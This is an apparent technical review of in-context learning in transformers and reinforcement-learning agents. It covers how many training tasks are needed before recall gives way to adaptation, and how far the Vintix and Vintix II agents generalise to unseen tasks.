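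More training usually made the context more useful. The accuracy gained from 256 transitions grew by 34.5 percentage points in the grid between the smallest and largest training budgets, and by 75.7 points in a second world with a key and a locked door. But at high budgets in the grid, the error in the predicted image features began to rise again on unseen pairs while it kept falling on the trained rules. The benefit of context for navigation fell from a peak of 45.9 points to 26.6. This benefit also declined when the researchers gave the planner the true distances to the goal, so poor goal estimates were not the only cause. The researchers call this pattern compositional overfitting.

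Wang and colleagues tried to distinguish learners from recognisers by measuring how much accuracy each loses when its context is corrupted. They trained one world model on 32,000 mazes and another on 128, then shuffled 20% or 50% of the observations in the context and left the actions in place. The model trained on more mazes lost more accuracy, which they take as a sign that it learned from context whereas the other relied on its weights. But in unseen mazes, the model trained on more mazes had also gained about twice as much image quality from an intact context (8.3 decibels against 4.0), so it had more to lose. The size of the loss is therefore weak evidence of how a model uses its context.

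### When the choice of actions narrows

*Vintix II* includes a test that measures the agent's uncertainty instead of its score. The researchers kept one observation fixed, gave the agent 0, 10, 100 or 500 transitions from a demonstrator, and sampled 100 actions for each context. The actions were widely spread when the context was empty and clustered more tightly as it grew, in tasks that included robot manipulation, driving and energy management. The paper presents this as consistent with posterior sampling.

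Recognition of trained tasks predicts the same narrowing. If the agent averages over trained tasks τ according to how well they fit the context *D*, the variance of its action *a* in state *s* is

$$\operatorname{Var}(a\mid s,D)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\tau\mid D}\big[\operatorname{Var}(a\mid s,\tau)\big]}_{\text{spread within each trained task}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_{\tau\mid D}\big(\mathbb{E}[a\mid s,\tau]\big)}_{\text{disagreement between trained tasks}}$$

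As evidence accumulates, one trained task usually comes to fit much better than the rest, and the disagreement disappears. This can happen even if the true task was never in training. Suppose the correct action in some situation is −1 in one trained task, +1 in another, and 0.2 in a new task. With an empty context, the agent picks −1 half the time and +1 half the time. Once the context favours the second trained task, the agent always picks +1, which is consistent but still wrong by 0.8.

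An agent that copies what the demonstrator did in similar situations would also narrow its choices. The test still shows that the context affects the agent's actions, which rules out recall and a fixed policy. Researchers could learn more by using held-out tasks and checking where the actions converge. If they converge close to the best action for the new task and far from the best action for every trained task, recognition is a poor explanation. Filling the context with random behaviour instead of demonstrations would prevent simple copying.

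### Evidence from inside the network

Inspecting the network can show which parts of its behaviour come from training and which from context. Fang and Rajan studied small transformers that navigated grids and branching mazes. They first compared one with Q-learning trained on the same recorded experience, and the transformer did better. In the mazes, Q-learning did about as well as the transformer from places visited before a reward, but worse from places that the recording reached only after the last reward. Q-learning passes value backwards along recorded moves, so it learns nothing from a path that only leads away from the goal. The transformer had learned in training how to reverse such a path.

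They then examined how the network's internal activity changed as the context grew. After one transition in a new grid, the activity for different cells had no spatial order. After 250 transitions, the arrangement of the activity resembled the grid's layout, most clearly in the second of the three layers. The resemblance was almost as strong when the context contained no rewards. A test that removes the rewards and measures only the score would therefore miss something the network had learned from its context.

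The activity for a given cell also became similar across grids, although each grid used new random patterns to represent its cells. All the grids had the same 5 × 5 layout, so the network could learn that layout in training and recognise it in a new grid. But its weights could not have stored the positions of patterns it had never seen, so it had to learn those from the context.

Blocking a network's access to memories gives better evidence of what it uses than finding a quantity in its activity, because the network may not use that quantity. The network did not need memories of the cells between its position and the goal. But it chose worse actions when its second layer could not access memories of places near its current cell or near the goal. Blocking the same memories in the first or third layer made little difference. This suggests that the network compares its position with the goal's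 in the second layer.

In the branching mazes, the agent chose as well as before when the researchers limited its last layer to memories of its current place, because earlier layers had already marked the path to the reward. The moves recorded in those memories could lead towards the goal or away from it. The agent chose worse when the researchers left only memories without the mark for that path.

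## How many training tasks does it take before recall gives way to adaptation?

A network trained on a handful of tasks can store the answer to each one and use its context only to identify the current task. As the number of tasks grows, storing them all gets harder, and a general method for inferring new tasks from context may become easier to learn. Researchers have studied this change most closely in linear regression, where the memorising and general solutions both have exact formulas.

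### Two ways to solve a regression task

In this setting, a task is a hidden vector **w**. The context contains example inputs **x**<sub>j</sub> with their targets

$$y_j=\mathbf w^{\top}\mathbf x_j+\varepsilon_j ,$$

where ε is random noise with variance σ². The network has to predict the target for a new input. To make the expected squared error as small as possible, it should average all possible task vectors, weighting each by its probability given the examples, and apply the result to the new input. The best prediction therefore depends on which task vectors were possible in the first place.

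Suppose that training drew on a pool of *M* task vectors, all equally often. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each vector is proportional to how well it explains the examples. With normally distributed noise, the best estimate is

$$\hat{\mathbf w}_{\text{pool}}=\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\,\mathbf w^{(i)},\qquad p_i\;\propto\;\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j\big(y_j-\mathbf w^{(i)\top}\mathbf x_j\big)^2\Big),$$

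where the *p<sub>i</sub>* add up to 1. This is task recognition in its purest form. It has the same structure as the sum over training tasks that describes an ideal Decision-Pretrained Transformer.

Now suppose that the task vectors come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction, so that any vector is possible. Up to a constant, the log probability of **w** given the examples is

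$$-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert \mathbf y-X\mathbf w\rVert^2-\frac12\lVert\mathbf w\rVert^2 ,$$

where the rows of *X* are the inputs. This is again a normal distribution, so its mean lies at its peak. Setting the gradient to zero gives

$$\hat{\mathbf w}_{\text{ridge}}=(X^{\top}X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\top}\mathbf y .$$

Statisticians call this ridge regression. It fits a line to the examples but pulls the estimate towards zero, and the pull weakens as examples accumulate.

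A case with one dimension shows the difference. Let the pool contain only −1 and +1, and let the new task be *w* = 0.4. Every input is 1, the noise variance is 0.25, and every observed target happens to be exactly 0.4. After one example, the exponent is −0.6²/0.5 = −0.72 for the vector +1 and −1.4²/0.5 = −3.92 for −1. That makes +1 about 24.5 times as probable as −1, so the pool estimate is 23.5/25.5 ≈ 0.92. Ridge regression gives 0.4/1.25 = 0.32. After *n* examples, the estimates are

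$$\hat w_{\text{pool}}=\tanh(1.6\,n)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat w_{\text{ridge}}=\frac{0.4\,n}{n+0.25}.$$

The table adds the same calculation for the trained task *w* = 1, with every observed target equal to 1.

| Examples | New task 0.4: pool | New task 0.4: ridge | Trained task 1: pool | Trained task 1: ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
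| 4 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

As the pool predictor sees more evidence from the new task, it puts more probability on the wrong answer. On the trained task, the pool predictor and the learner both approach the right answer, but the pool predictor gets close sooner. It would therefore score higher than the learner on a test that used only trained tasks.

### A threshold in regression

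Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, asked which of the two predictors a transformer comes to resemble. Their task vectors had eight dimensions, the noise variance was 0.25 and the context held up to 16 examples. They drew pools of different sizes, up to about a million vectors, from a normal distribution. The main network trained on 128 million sequences for every pool size, each sequence with fresh inputs and noise, so the number of tasks could vary without changing the amount of data.

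For any finite pool, the pool predictor has the lowest possible training loss. With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer behaved like the pool predictor, doing very well on trained vectors and badly on new ones. With larger pools, it moved towards ridge regression and did much better than the pool predictor on new vectors, but slightly worse on trained ones.

This change was gradual, but a sharp threshold appeared when the researchers gave the network two or four times as many sequences per task. With fewer than about 2<sup>14.5</sup> tasks (roughly 23,000), the extra data made the network more like the pool predictor, and with more tasks it made the network more like ridge regression. More data on too few tasks can thus make a network worse at new ones. A smaller transformer had its threshold near 2<sup>11.5</sup> tasks (about 2,900), and training it four times as long did not move the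 threshold.

A transformer can gain some ability on new tasks with fewer training tasks than the threshold. Raventós and colleagues also tested vectors halfway between pairs of trained vectors. With 1,024 tasks, the larger transformer beat the pool predictor on these vectors but fell short of ridge regression, which it matched with 32,768 tasks.

The researchers tested whether the network was still storing the whole pool, but imprecisely. They replaced each stored vector in the pool predictor with a small cloud of vectors and chose the cloud size that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this predictor, so an imprecise memory of the pool does not explain its performance.

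Making the small network wider or deeper raised the threshold, presumably because a larger network can store more vectors. Weight decay lowered it but also made the predictions worse. In a still larger network, the threshold rose from about 2<sup>14</sup> to 2<sup>15</sup> to 2<sup>16</sup> as the dimension of the task vectors rose from 8 to 16 to 32. These experiments ended after a finite number of steps, with a learning rate that shrank towards the end. The pool predictor has the lower training loss even above the threshold, so the experiments cannot rule out that a network would eventually return to it.

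### What simpler models explain

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, calculated the transition for a simplified transformer layer. The main part of its prediction is

$$\hat y\;\approx\;\mathbf x^{\top}\,\Gamma\,\Big(\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{j=1}^{\ell}y_j\,\mathbf x_j\Big),$$

where ℓ is the number of examples. The term in brackets is a rough estimate of the task vector, which the layer computes from the context. Training can only change the matrix Γ. Lu and colleagues let the dimension grow, with the number of tasks and the context length growing in proportion to it and the number of training sequences growing with its square. As the ratio of tasks to dimensions increased, the model changed from memorising its training tasks to learning new ones. The same scaling held in their experiments with full transformers, and it agrees with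 the thresholds of Raventós and colleagues, which doubled when the dimension doubled.

However, the threshold of 23,000 tasks in eight dimensions is nearly 3,000 times the dimension. The simplified layer probably makes the transition much earlier because a single matrix cannot store thousands of separate vectors. It can only specialise in the directions where the training vectors lie, whereas a deep transformer can store many of them individually.

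Gu, Xu and Zdeborová (2026) showed in *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* that network design also matters. In their tasks, the target is a curved function of the input's component along a hidden 32-dimensional vector. They trained two one-layer networks on a pool of just 24 tasks, with 1,024 examples in each context. The "feature learner" applies attention to the raw inputs, then applies a learned curve to the result. The "kernel learner" expands each input into 559 fixed features, then applies attention to those. In the table, a network that always predicts zero would have an error of 1.

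| Training sequences | Feature learner, trained tasks | Feature learner, new tasks | Kernel learner, trained tasks | Kernel learner, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36,864 | 0.061 | 0.421 | 0.088 | 0.675 |
| 1,200,000 | 0.046 | 0.354 | 0.037 | 0.657 |
| Unlimited (predicted) | 0.035 | 0.357 | 0.023 | 0.671 |

With enough data, the kernel learner did better on trained tasks, but its error on new tasks remained almost twice as large. Unlimited data would not help either network much with new tasks, partly because of geometry. Twenty-four vectors cover at most 24 of the 32 dimensions, so on average a quarter of a new vector's squared length lies in directions that no training task contained. In the kernel learner's 559 dimensions, 24 tasks leave far more uncovered. A pool large enough for one network may therefore be too small for another that represents the same tasks differently.

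### When the new task is a different kind of function

In all these regression experiments, the test tasks belonged to the same family as the training tasks. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, tested transformers on other families. They trained one on linear functions, one on quadratic functions and one on small neural networks, then tested each on all three. Given enough examples from an unfamiliar family, each transformer did about as well as a model from its own training family fitted to those examples by gradient descent. The transformer trained on linear functions, for example, behaved as if it were fitting a straight line to a curve.

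The researchers also trained a fourth transformer on all three families. On other families, such as cubic functions, its error was close to that of whichever single-family transformer did best. They call this algorithm selection. For a simplified mixture of regression tasks, they prove that the ideal predictor gives more weight to training tasks that fit the examples well and have similar inputs.

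Wang, Wang and colleagues then varied the number of linear training tasks from 1,000 to 1,000,000, far beyond the threshold in the 2023 experiments. The extra tasks did not improve performance on quadratic functions or neural networks. They present this as a refutation of Raventós and colleagues, who drew their new vectors from the same normal distribution as the trained ones.

The two results are compatible, though. A transformer above the threshold has learned something close to ridge regression, which can fit any linear function but only linear functions. The quadratic targets were weighted sums of squared inputs. For inputs from a standard normal distribution, the covariance between such a target and any one input is

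$$\operatorname{Cov}\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i^2,\;x_j\Big)=w_j\,\mathbb E[x_j^3]=0 ,$$

so a straight line through the examples has nothing to find. Even a perfect linear learner would fail this test, and a million linear tasks give a network no reason to learn about squares. Enough tasks can turn a recogniser of individual vectors into a learner of the whole family, but across families the network may still be a recogniser.

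A new task can also lie outside the training distribution but belong to the same family as the training tasks. If the task in the one-dimensional example were *w* = 5, which is extremely rare under the normal distribution, ridge regression would still estimate it as 4.92 after 16 examples. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) describes diversity in terms of low-dimensional subspaces and proves that it can let a model handle regions where the training distribution has zero density. Whether a model can solve an unfamiliar task therefore depends on what it learned from the familiar ones, not only on whether training included similar values.

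Function selection also complicates the evidence that language models learn new tasks. Pan and colleagues had treated success with arbitrary labels as a sign of task learning. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that training on more labels helped a transformer use labels it had never seen, but only if the rule behind them was of a trained kind. The transformer could work out the familiar rule, find a similar example in the context and copy its label. They also tested the language model Llama-3-8B on examples of a random linear rule with ten classes, and its accuracy stayed near the 10% expected from guessing. A small transformer trained on such rules did well on a similar task. The researchers conclude that Llama failed mainly because the rule was unfamiliar.

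### Few games, many levels

For agents, the number of tasks is harder to define. In *Generalization to New Sequential Decision Making Tasks with In-Context Learning*, Raparthy, Hambro and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on expert play in MiniHack, a set of dungeon tasks. Each task has many random levels with different layouts. At test time, the agent received one or more expert demonstrations from the same level of an unseen task.

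The researchers compared training on 1, 8 and 12 tasks. Even with few training tasks, a demonstration helped on some unseen tasks, and the benefit plateaued beyond a certain number. Twelve is far fewer than the thousands of tasks used in regression, but each task contributed many levels. In another experiment, all the training levels came from a single task. As their number grew from 2,000 to 100,000, the agent began to do better with a demonstration than without one, and its score plateaued at about 30,000 levels. The number of levels may therefore matter as much as the number of named tasks.

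The content of the training sequences also mattered. Each sequence held several episodes from one task, and the researchers varied how often at least two of them came from the same level. A demonstration helped most when every sequence included such a pair. Episodes from other levels reveal little about the current level's layout, so training does less to teach the agent to use them. An agent trained on 100,000 levels of one task, with only one episode per sequence, scored −0.32 on the unseen Labyrinth task despite receiving a demonstration. An agent trained on sequences of several episodes scored 0.78.

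Randomness during training also seemed to help. In some training runs, the environment repeated the agent's previous action 10% of the time. Agents trained this way scored 0.96 in an ordinary Labyrinth and 0.85 in a random one, compared with 0.82 and 0.71 for agents trained without randomness. Scores varied by up to 0.17 between runs, so the evidence is modest, but there is a plausible explanation. Without randomness, an expert plays a level the same way every time, so the network can predict its actions by copying an earlier episode.

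Raparthy and colleagues also measured how often the agent chose the demonstrated action in states that the demonstration included. On two MazeWalk tasks, it scored well but seldom matched the demonstration. Training had included a smaller MazeWalk, so the agent was probably relying on its weights. On Labyrinth, it scored well and usually matched the demonstration. On the new MiniHack tasks, it also did better than a lookup table of the demonstrated actions, so it could handle some states that the demonstration did not cover. This is evidence that it can learn by imitation, though not by trial and error.

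### Worlds that a program generates

A program that generates tasks at random can supply far more than researchers could design by hand. In *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) generated small worlds called AnyMDP, in which the rewards and the effects of actions are random. The best states are hard to reach by chance, so an agent has to explore systematically. To train their agent, OmniRL, they recorded several kinds of behaviour and labelled every step with the optimal action.

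One of their experiments resembles the regression studies. They always trained on 128,000 sequences but drew them from 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 128,000 worlds, each with 16 states and 5 actions. They measured how much of the initial prediction error disappeared as the context grew.

| Training worlds | Reduction, trained worlds | Reduction, unseen worlds | Steps to an 80% reduction, trained | Steps to an 80% reduction, unseen | Best training iteration for unseen worlds |
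|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Over 81.0% | 17.9% | 880 | Not reached | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | Over 65.4% | 38.0% | Not reached | Not reached | 14,000 |
| 10,000 | At least 86.6% | 84.4% | 2,400 | 3,900 | 72,000 |
| 128,000 | At least 84.5% | At least 84.8% | 5,200 | 5,100 | 80,000 or later |

With 100 training worlds, context helped a great deal in trained worlds and very little in unseen ones, as expected of a model that recognises worlds from training. Most of this difference disappeared between 1,000 and 10,000 worlds. It was gone at 128,000 worlds, where each world contributed a single sequence.

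The network also adapted more slowly after training on more worlds. It needed 880 steps in a trained world after training on 100 worlds, but 5,200 after training on 128,000. Similarly, in the one-dimensional regression example, the pool predictor was already right after one example of a trained task, while ridge regression had reached only 0.80. A learner that allows for more possibilities needs more evidence, so a short test can favour the agent that generalises worse, especially if the test tasks resemble the training tasks.

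OmniRL also worked in environments that it had not trained on. In a 10 × 10 Dark Room, it closed 91.7% of the gap between random and optimal play after about 2,800 steps, while a form of Q-learning needed 31,100 steps to reach 89%. This is better evidence of adaptation than the usual Dark Room result, because OmniRL had trained on random worlds and could not have learned from them how cells fit together in a grid. In a version of the game FrozenLake with slippery ice, it reached 79.5%, against 96% for Q-learning. Wang, Shao and colleagues had to fit each environment into at most 128 states and 5 actions, and they report that suitable reward shaping was important.

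The kind of training world mattered as well as the number. A second copy of the agent was trained on worlds from Garnet, an older generator whose good states are easier to reach. It scored 99% in small new Garnet worlds but only 48% in AnyMDP worlds of the same size, and 0% on a pendulum task where the first agent scored between 73% and 92%.

Adapting to new tasks has been much harder in more complicated worlds. In *XLand-100B*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2024) recorded complete learning histories for 28,876 tasks in a grid world where the agent has to combine objects according to hidden rules, and for 10,000 simpler tasks that have a goal but no rules. They trained Algorithm Distillation on each set and tested it for 500 episodes on 1,024 unseen tasks. After training on the simpler set, its average return rose from about 0.28 to 0.4, whereas the agents whose learning was recorded had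 finished with an average of 0.915 on their own tasks. After training on the larger set, it improved faster but reached a similar final return.

Too few tasks is only one possible cause, because Algorithm Distillation also did badly on the more complicated tasks it had trained on. If a network has not learned its training tasks, we cannot use it to judge whether there were enough of them. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer did not learn in context even on the simplest tasks. Nikulin and colleagues attribute this to the agent's limited view of the grid, which means a single observation does not reveal the full state.

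*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) used games instead of random worlds. It trained a language model over several episodes of games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack, then tested it on others such as Mastermind and mazes. After this training, Qwen3-14B matched GPT-5.2 on the unseen games. Each training game came in 512 versions, so there were a handful of training tasks if one counts games, or thousands if one counts versions. The model's pretraining text may also have described the test games.

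### In-context learning can fade

The best iterations in the AnyMDP table also show that, with 10,000 training worlds or fewer, further training eventually worsened the network's performance in unseen worlds while still improving it in trained worlds. The decline began earlier with smaller pools.

Researchers had seen the same pattern in simpler tasks. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) trained transformers to label items when the context contained a relevant labelled example. The network first learned to use the example and later came to rely on its weights, even though the context was enough to solve every training case. The training loss fell throughout, so it did not reveal this change. In-context learning had looked permanent because earlier experiments stopped after 500,000 steps, before it peaked.

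During training, models may lose the ability to handle new items first. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) tested whether BERT-style language models could infer from context whether a word was a noun or an adjective. For words the models had never seen, this ability fell to chance after fairly few training steps. Their use of context for familiar words faded much more slowly.

A network may also keep using its context after it has stopped learning from it. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) found that the later strategy still takes the labels from the context, but relies on the weights to decide which label belongs to the item. From about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, the network used both this strategy and in-context learning. Emptying the context would also hurt the performance of a network that used only the later strategy,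 so it could pass that test without being able to learn a new pairing.

*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the rise and fall of in-context learning with a simplified model, in which a gate selects between a predictor that uses the weights and one that uses the context. Such a gate should switch to the weight-based predictor once it becomes the more accurate of the two on the training data.

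The number of training tasks affects whether the ability to adapt to new tasks fades during training. In regression below the threshold, the small transformer of Raventós and colleagues first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it. For pools of up to about 1,000 tasks, the time before this turning point grew roughly in proportion to *M*<sup>0.47</sup>, where *M* is the number of tasks, so ten times as many tasks delayed it about threefold. Well above the threshold, there was no turning point even after 2 million steps. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a simplified model with ten-dimensional inputs. The error on new tasks rose during training with 10 tasks and fell steadily with 100.

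The result can therefore depend on when in training the agent is tested. An agent trained on 100 AnyMDP worlds would look most adaptable at iteration 2,000 and much less so later. Researchers who want to know what a particular agent can do should test the final version that people will use. To find out whether a training method can produce a learner at all, they should test versions saved throughout training. They then need one set of held-out tasks to choose the best version and another to score it, because scoring it on the tasks used to choose it would inflate the result.

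### Why the thresholds do not transfer to control tasks

It would be convenient if about 20,000 tasks were enough for any agent. The experiments so far suggest no such number.

| Setting | Training tasks | Result on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Regression, smaller transformer | About 2,900 | Threshold |
| Regression, larger transformer | About 23,000 | Threshold |
| Dark Room, new goals | 65 | About 85% of the highest possible return |
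| MiniHack, with demonstrations | 12, with many levels each | Success on some tasks |
| AnyMDP, 16 states | 1,000 and 10,000 | Error reduced by 38% and 84% |
| XLand-100B | 28,876 | Return of about 0.4 |

Dark Room needs few tasks because a simple rule covers all of them. The regression thresholds changed with the dimension, network size and weight decay, so they would not apply even to a different regression problem.

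Training tasks are also harder to count in control. Each regression task is drawn independently from a known distribution, so the size of the pool describes its diversity fairly well, but control tasks can differ in several ways at once. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) separately varies the number of layouts, object assignments and task structures while keeping the amount of training fixed. Its agents keep updating their weights, so it does not measure in-context learning, but the same distinctions apply. An agent trained on ten thousand layouts of one task might learn to find its way around new layouts without learning anything about new goals.

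An agent must also collect its own evidence. A regression network receives 16 informative examples whatever it predicts, but an agent that explores badly may never receive a reward. Even an agent that has learned most of what it needs can fail. On two unseen MiniHack tasks, Raparthy and colleagues' agent usually chose the demonstrated action but still scored poorly, because a few mistakes put it in situations it could not recover from. Training on more tasks might not have fixed this problem.

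The method for finding a threshold carries over to other settings better than the threshold itself. Researchers can keep the amount of data fixed, vary the number of tasks and then check whether further training on the same tasks raises or lowers the score on unseen ones. By this measure, 10,000 AnyMDP worlds were too few, because performance in unseen worlds peaked at iteration 72,000 and then declined. With 128,000 worlds, performance had not declined by iteration 80,000, when training ended. That number of worlds may be above the threshold, or performance may have declined later if training had continued.

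## How far do the reported gains of generalist agents on unseen tasks go?

Generalist agents train on far fewer tasks than the networks in the regression experiments, but their tasks differ much more from one another. A single network may have to steer a car, heat a building and open a door with a robot hand. Two related agents, Vintix (2025) and Vintix II (2026), can be examined closely because their developers published a score for every task. Vintix II does much better than Vintix on unseen tasks, but most of its successes are on new versions of tasks it trained on, and it has mastered few new skills even with demonstrations.

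### The first Vintix

Polubarov and colleagues drew Vintix's 87 training tasks from four domains: 45 Meta-World skills, 15 Bi-DexHands skills, 11 MuJoCo tasks and 16 Industrial-Benchmark setpoints. On these tasks, the agent improved over successive episodes from a cold start and nearly matched its demonstrators' performance, with an average normalised score of 0.95 on Meta-World. A copy trained without rewards ended with lower scores and, on Meta-World, also improved more slowly. The rewards evidently helped, but on trained tasks the agent may have needed them only to identify the task.

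The results on new skills were much worse. The paper describes one success and one failure in each of two domains. In Meta-World, the agent reached 47% of the demonstrator's score at unlocking a door but did no better than random actions at bin-picking. In Bi-DexHands, it reached 31% at opening a door inward but did worse than random actions with a kettle. The 47% seems to come from a single successful run, because the paper's full results give an average of 0.21 for the same skill. Polubarov and colleagues conclude that Vintix cannot yet handle significantly new tasks, and point out that even experiments in toy worlds had used many more training tasks.

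### What changed in Vintix II

The second agent has 928 million parameters, about three times as many as the first. It was trained on 209 tasks from ten domains, with about 710 million recorded transitions compared with 223 million for the first. It also uses the Decision-Pretrained Transformer's training method instead of Algorithm Distillation.

That method was designed for tasks with a handful of possible actions, where the network can give each one a probability. Robots and cars have continuous controls. A common solution is to predict one action with a bell curve around it, but this works badly when there are two good actions with a bad one between them, such as swerving left or right around an obstacle. *Vintix II* instead trains the network to turn random noise into an action. Each training step draws a noise vector *x*<sub>0</sub>, picks a point on the straight line from it to the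 demonstrator's action *a*\*, and minimises

$$\big\lVert v(h,x_t,t)-(a^{*}-x_0)\big\rVert^2,\qquad x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,a^{*}.$$

Here *h* is the transformer's summary of the context and the current observation, *t* is a random number between 0 and 1, and *v* is a small network that predicts which way to move. To choose an action, the agent starts from fresh noise and follows *v* in small steps from *t* = 0 to *t* = 1.

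The developers compared this method with a bell curve in models trained on one domain at a time. On held-out tasks with demonstrations, the method raised the score from 0.79 to 0.97 in SinerGym, which simulates heating and cooling in buildings, and from 0.39 to 0.46 in Meta-World. On unseen industrial setpoints, the bell curve did slightly better.

The full agent's headline results come from evaluations in which it was prompted with up to 2,500 transitions from a demonstrator. On held-out tasks, it reached 102% of the demonstrators' performance in MetaDrive (driving), 100% in ControlGym (controlling physical systems), 92% in SinerGym and 78% in CityLearn (managing household energy). It scored higher than the first Vintix, which was also given demonstrations, by 63 percentage points on Meta-World's ML45 split, 17 on Bi-DexHands and 4 on the MuJoCo tasks with changed physics. On Bi-DexHands,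 it still reached only 7% of the demonstrators' performance.

The paper also compares Vintix II with REGENT (Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues, 2024). When each agent had 25 demonstrations, Vintix II scored 8.2 points higher on ML45. On ML1, where the skills are familiar but the goals are new, it reached 85% from a cold start, 3 points more than REGENT reached with 100 demonstrations.

### New versions and new skills

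The paper describes its 46 held-out tasks as spanning ten domains, but its detailed results show 46 tasks in nine domains, plus the 11 modified MuJoCo tasks. Twenty-seven of the 46 tasks are of a familiar kind, but with a different weather, season, setpoint, road or physical system. The other 19 require new behaviours. The table counts the tasks in each domain that scored at least 0.9, using the paper's scores, which are rounded to one decimal place.

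| Domain | What is new | Held-out tasks | At least 0.9 from a cold start | At least 0.9 with demonstrations | Range with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SinerGym | Weather | 11 | 7 | 10 | 0.7 to 1.2 |
| Industrial-Benchmark | Setpoint | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 to 1.0 |
| CityLearn | Months of the year | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| MetaDrive | Road or obstacles | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.7 to 1.1 |
| ControlGym | Physical system | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1.0 |
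| **New versions, total** | | **27** | **18** | **20** | **0.7 to 1.2** |
| Kinetix | Physics puzzle | 6 | 1 | 1 | −0.1 to 1.0 |
| Meta-World | Skill | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0.0 to 1.0 |
| Bi-DexHands | Skill | 5 | 0 | 0 | −1.2 to 0.3 |
| HumEnv | Pose or movement of a humanoid | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 to 0.2 |
| **New behaviours, total** | | **19** | **1** | **4** | **−1.2 to 1.0** |

With demonstrations, every new version scored at least 0.7. Four of the new behaviours reached 0.9, and the other 15 scored 0.4 or less. One of those 15 is the hand-over task, which the agent could not attempt.

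Two tasks could belong in either group. The only new behaviour on which the agent succeeded from a cold start was a Kinetix puzzle called arm-hard, and training had included three other arm puzzles. In ControlGym's Schrödinger task, the agent controls a system governed by an equation that was absent from training, and only one training task shared its observation and action format. The agent scored 1.0 on this task with demonstrations, but −4.5 from a cold start, far worse than random actions. If the two tasks swapped groups, the agent would still succeed on four of the 19 new behaviours with demonstrations, but on none from a cold start.

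Similarity to a training task did not guarantee success. Training included an easy version of a walking puzzle in Kinetix, yet the agent scored only 0.2 on the harder version. It had also learned to drive a unicycle left and right but scored 0.4 at balancing one.

The failures in HumEnv are weaker evidence about adaptation, because the agent did not master most of that domain's training tasks either. It reached 0.9 on only 4 of the 12, even with demonstrations.

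### When one policy can drive on every road

In MetaDrive, a fixed policy may be enough for the held-out maps. The developers used three controllers to demonstrate driving on all 21 maps. One handled the maps with circular roads, another the maps with obstacles, and the third the rest. Each of the four held-out maps was therefore demonstrated by a controller that also drove on training maps. An agent that learned to imitate these controllers could match them on a new road by responding to what it observes, without using earlier episodes, so the average of 1.02 on held-out maps is very little evidence of in-context learning.

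Each of CityLearn's demonstrators, by contrast, is tailored to a single month. An optimiser plans the best energy use for the whole month, apparently using data on future demand. Vintix II matched these demonstrators on all 20 training tasks from a cold start, which suggests that its weights stored information about those months. It scored 0.8 on the four held-out tasks.

Demonstrations did not raise that score, although 2,500 transitions cover a month more than three times. If demand is the same on each pass, the demonstrations show a good action for almost every hour, and an agent that could copy them accurately should have come closer to 1.0. The score looks more like the result of a reasonable general policy for managing energy than of learning about the new month.

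SinerGym gives better evidence that the context matters. In one of its buildings under the held-out weather, the agent scored higher with demonstrations than from a cold start, rising from −0.1 to 0.7 in September and from 0.4 to 0.9 in winter. But demonstrations also raised its scores on the same building's two trained September tasks, from 0.0 and 0.1 to 0.9 on both. The demonstrations may therefore have helped it recognise a familiar kind of task that it could not identify from its own experience.

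### How much came from the new method?

*Vintix II* also compares the agent with a version of the first Vintix enlarged to the same size. The table gives both agents' average scores on held-out tasks, including the modified MuJoCo tasks.

| Domain | Enlarged Vintix, cold start | Vintix II, cold start | Enlarged Vintix, demonstrations | Vintix II, demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SinerGym | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
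| Industrial-Benchmark | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| CityLearn | 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| MetaDrive | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| ControlGym | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MuJoCo | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Kinetix | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Meta-World | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.69 |
| Bi-DexHands | −0.45 | −0.43 | −0.42 | 0.07 |
| HumEnv | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

With demonstrations, the older method did just as well in MetaDrive, ControlGym and MuJoCo, and almost as well in CityLearn. The largest gains were in SinerGym and Meta-World. The gain in Bi-DexHands was also large, but it only took the agent from far below random performance to slightly above it.

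The comparison may exaggerate the benefit of the new method. On unseen setpoints, the enlarged Vintix scored 0.42 from a cold start, whereas the original had scored between 0.96 and 0.98. Enlarging Vintix or adding more domains seems to have made it worse at something it could already do. With better tuning, it might have scored closer to the new method.

The paper found that a cold start worked about as well as demonstrations in eight of the ten domains, but none of the eight is a clear case of an agent discovering a new skill by itself. The table shows that the agent did well either way in six of these domains. It might have learned each task quickly from its own experience, or its trained behaviour might have worked without any adaptation. In the other two, Kinetix and HumEnv, it did badly either way.

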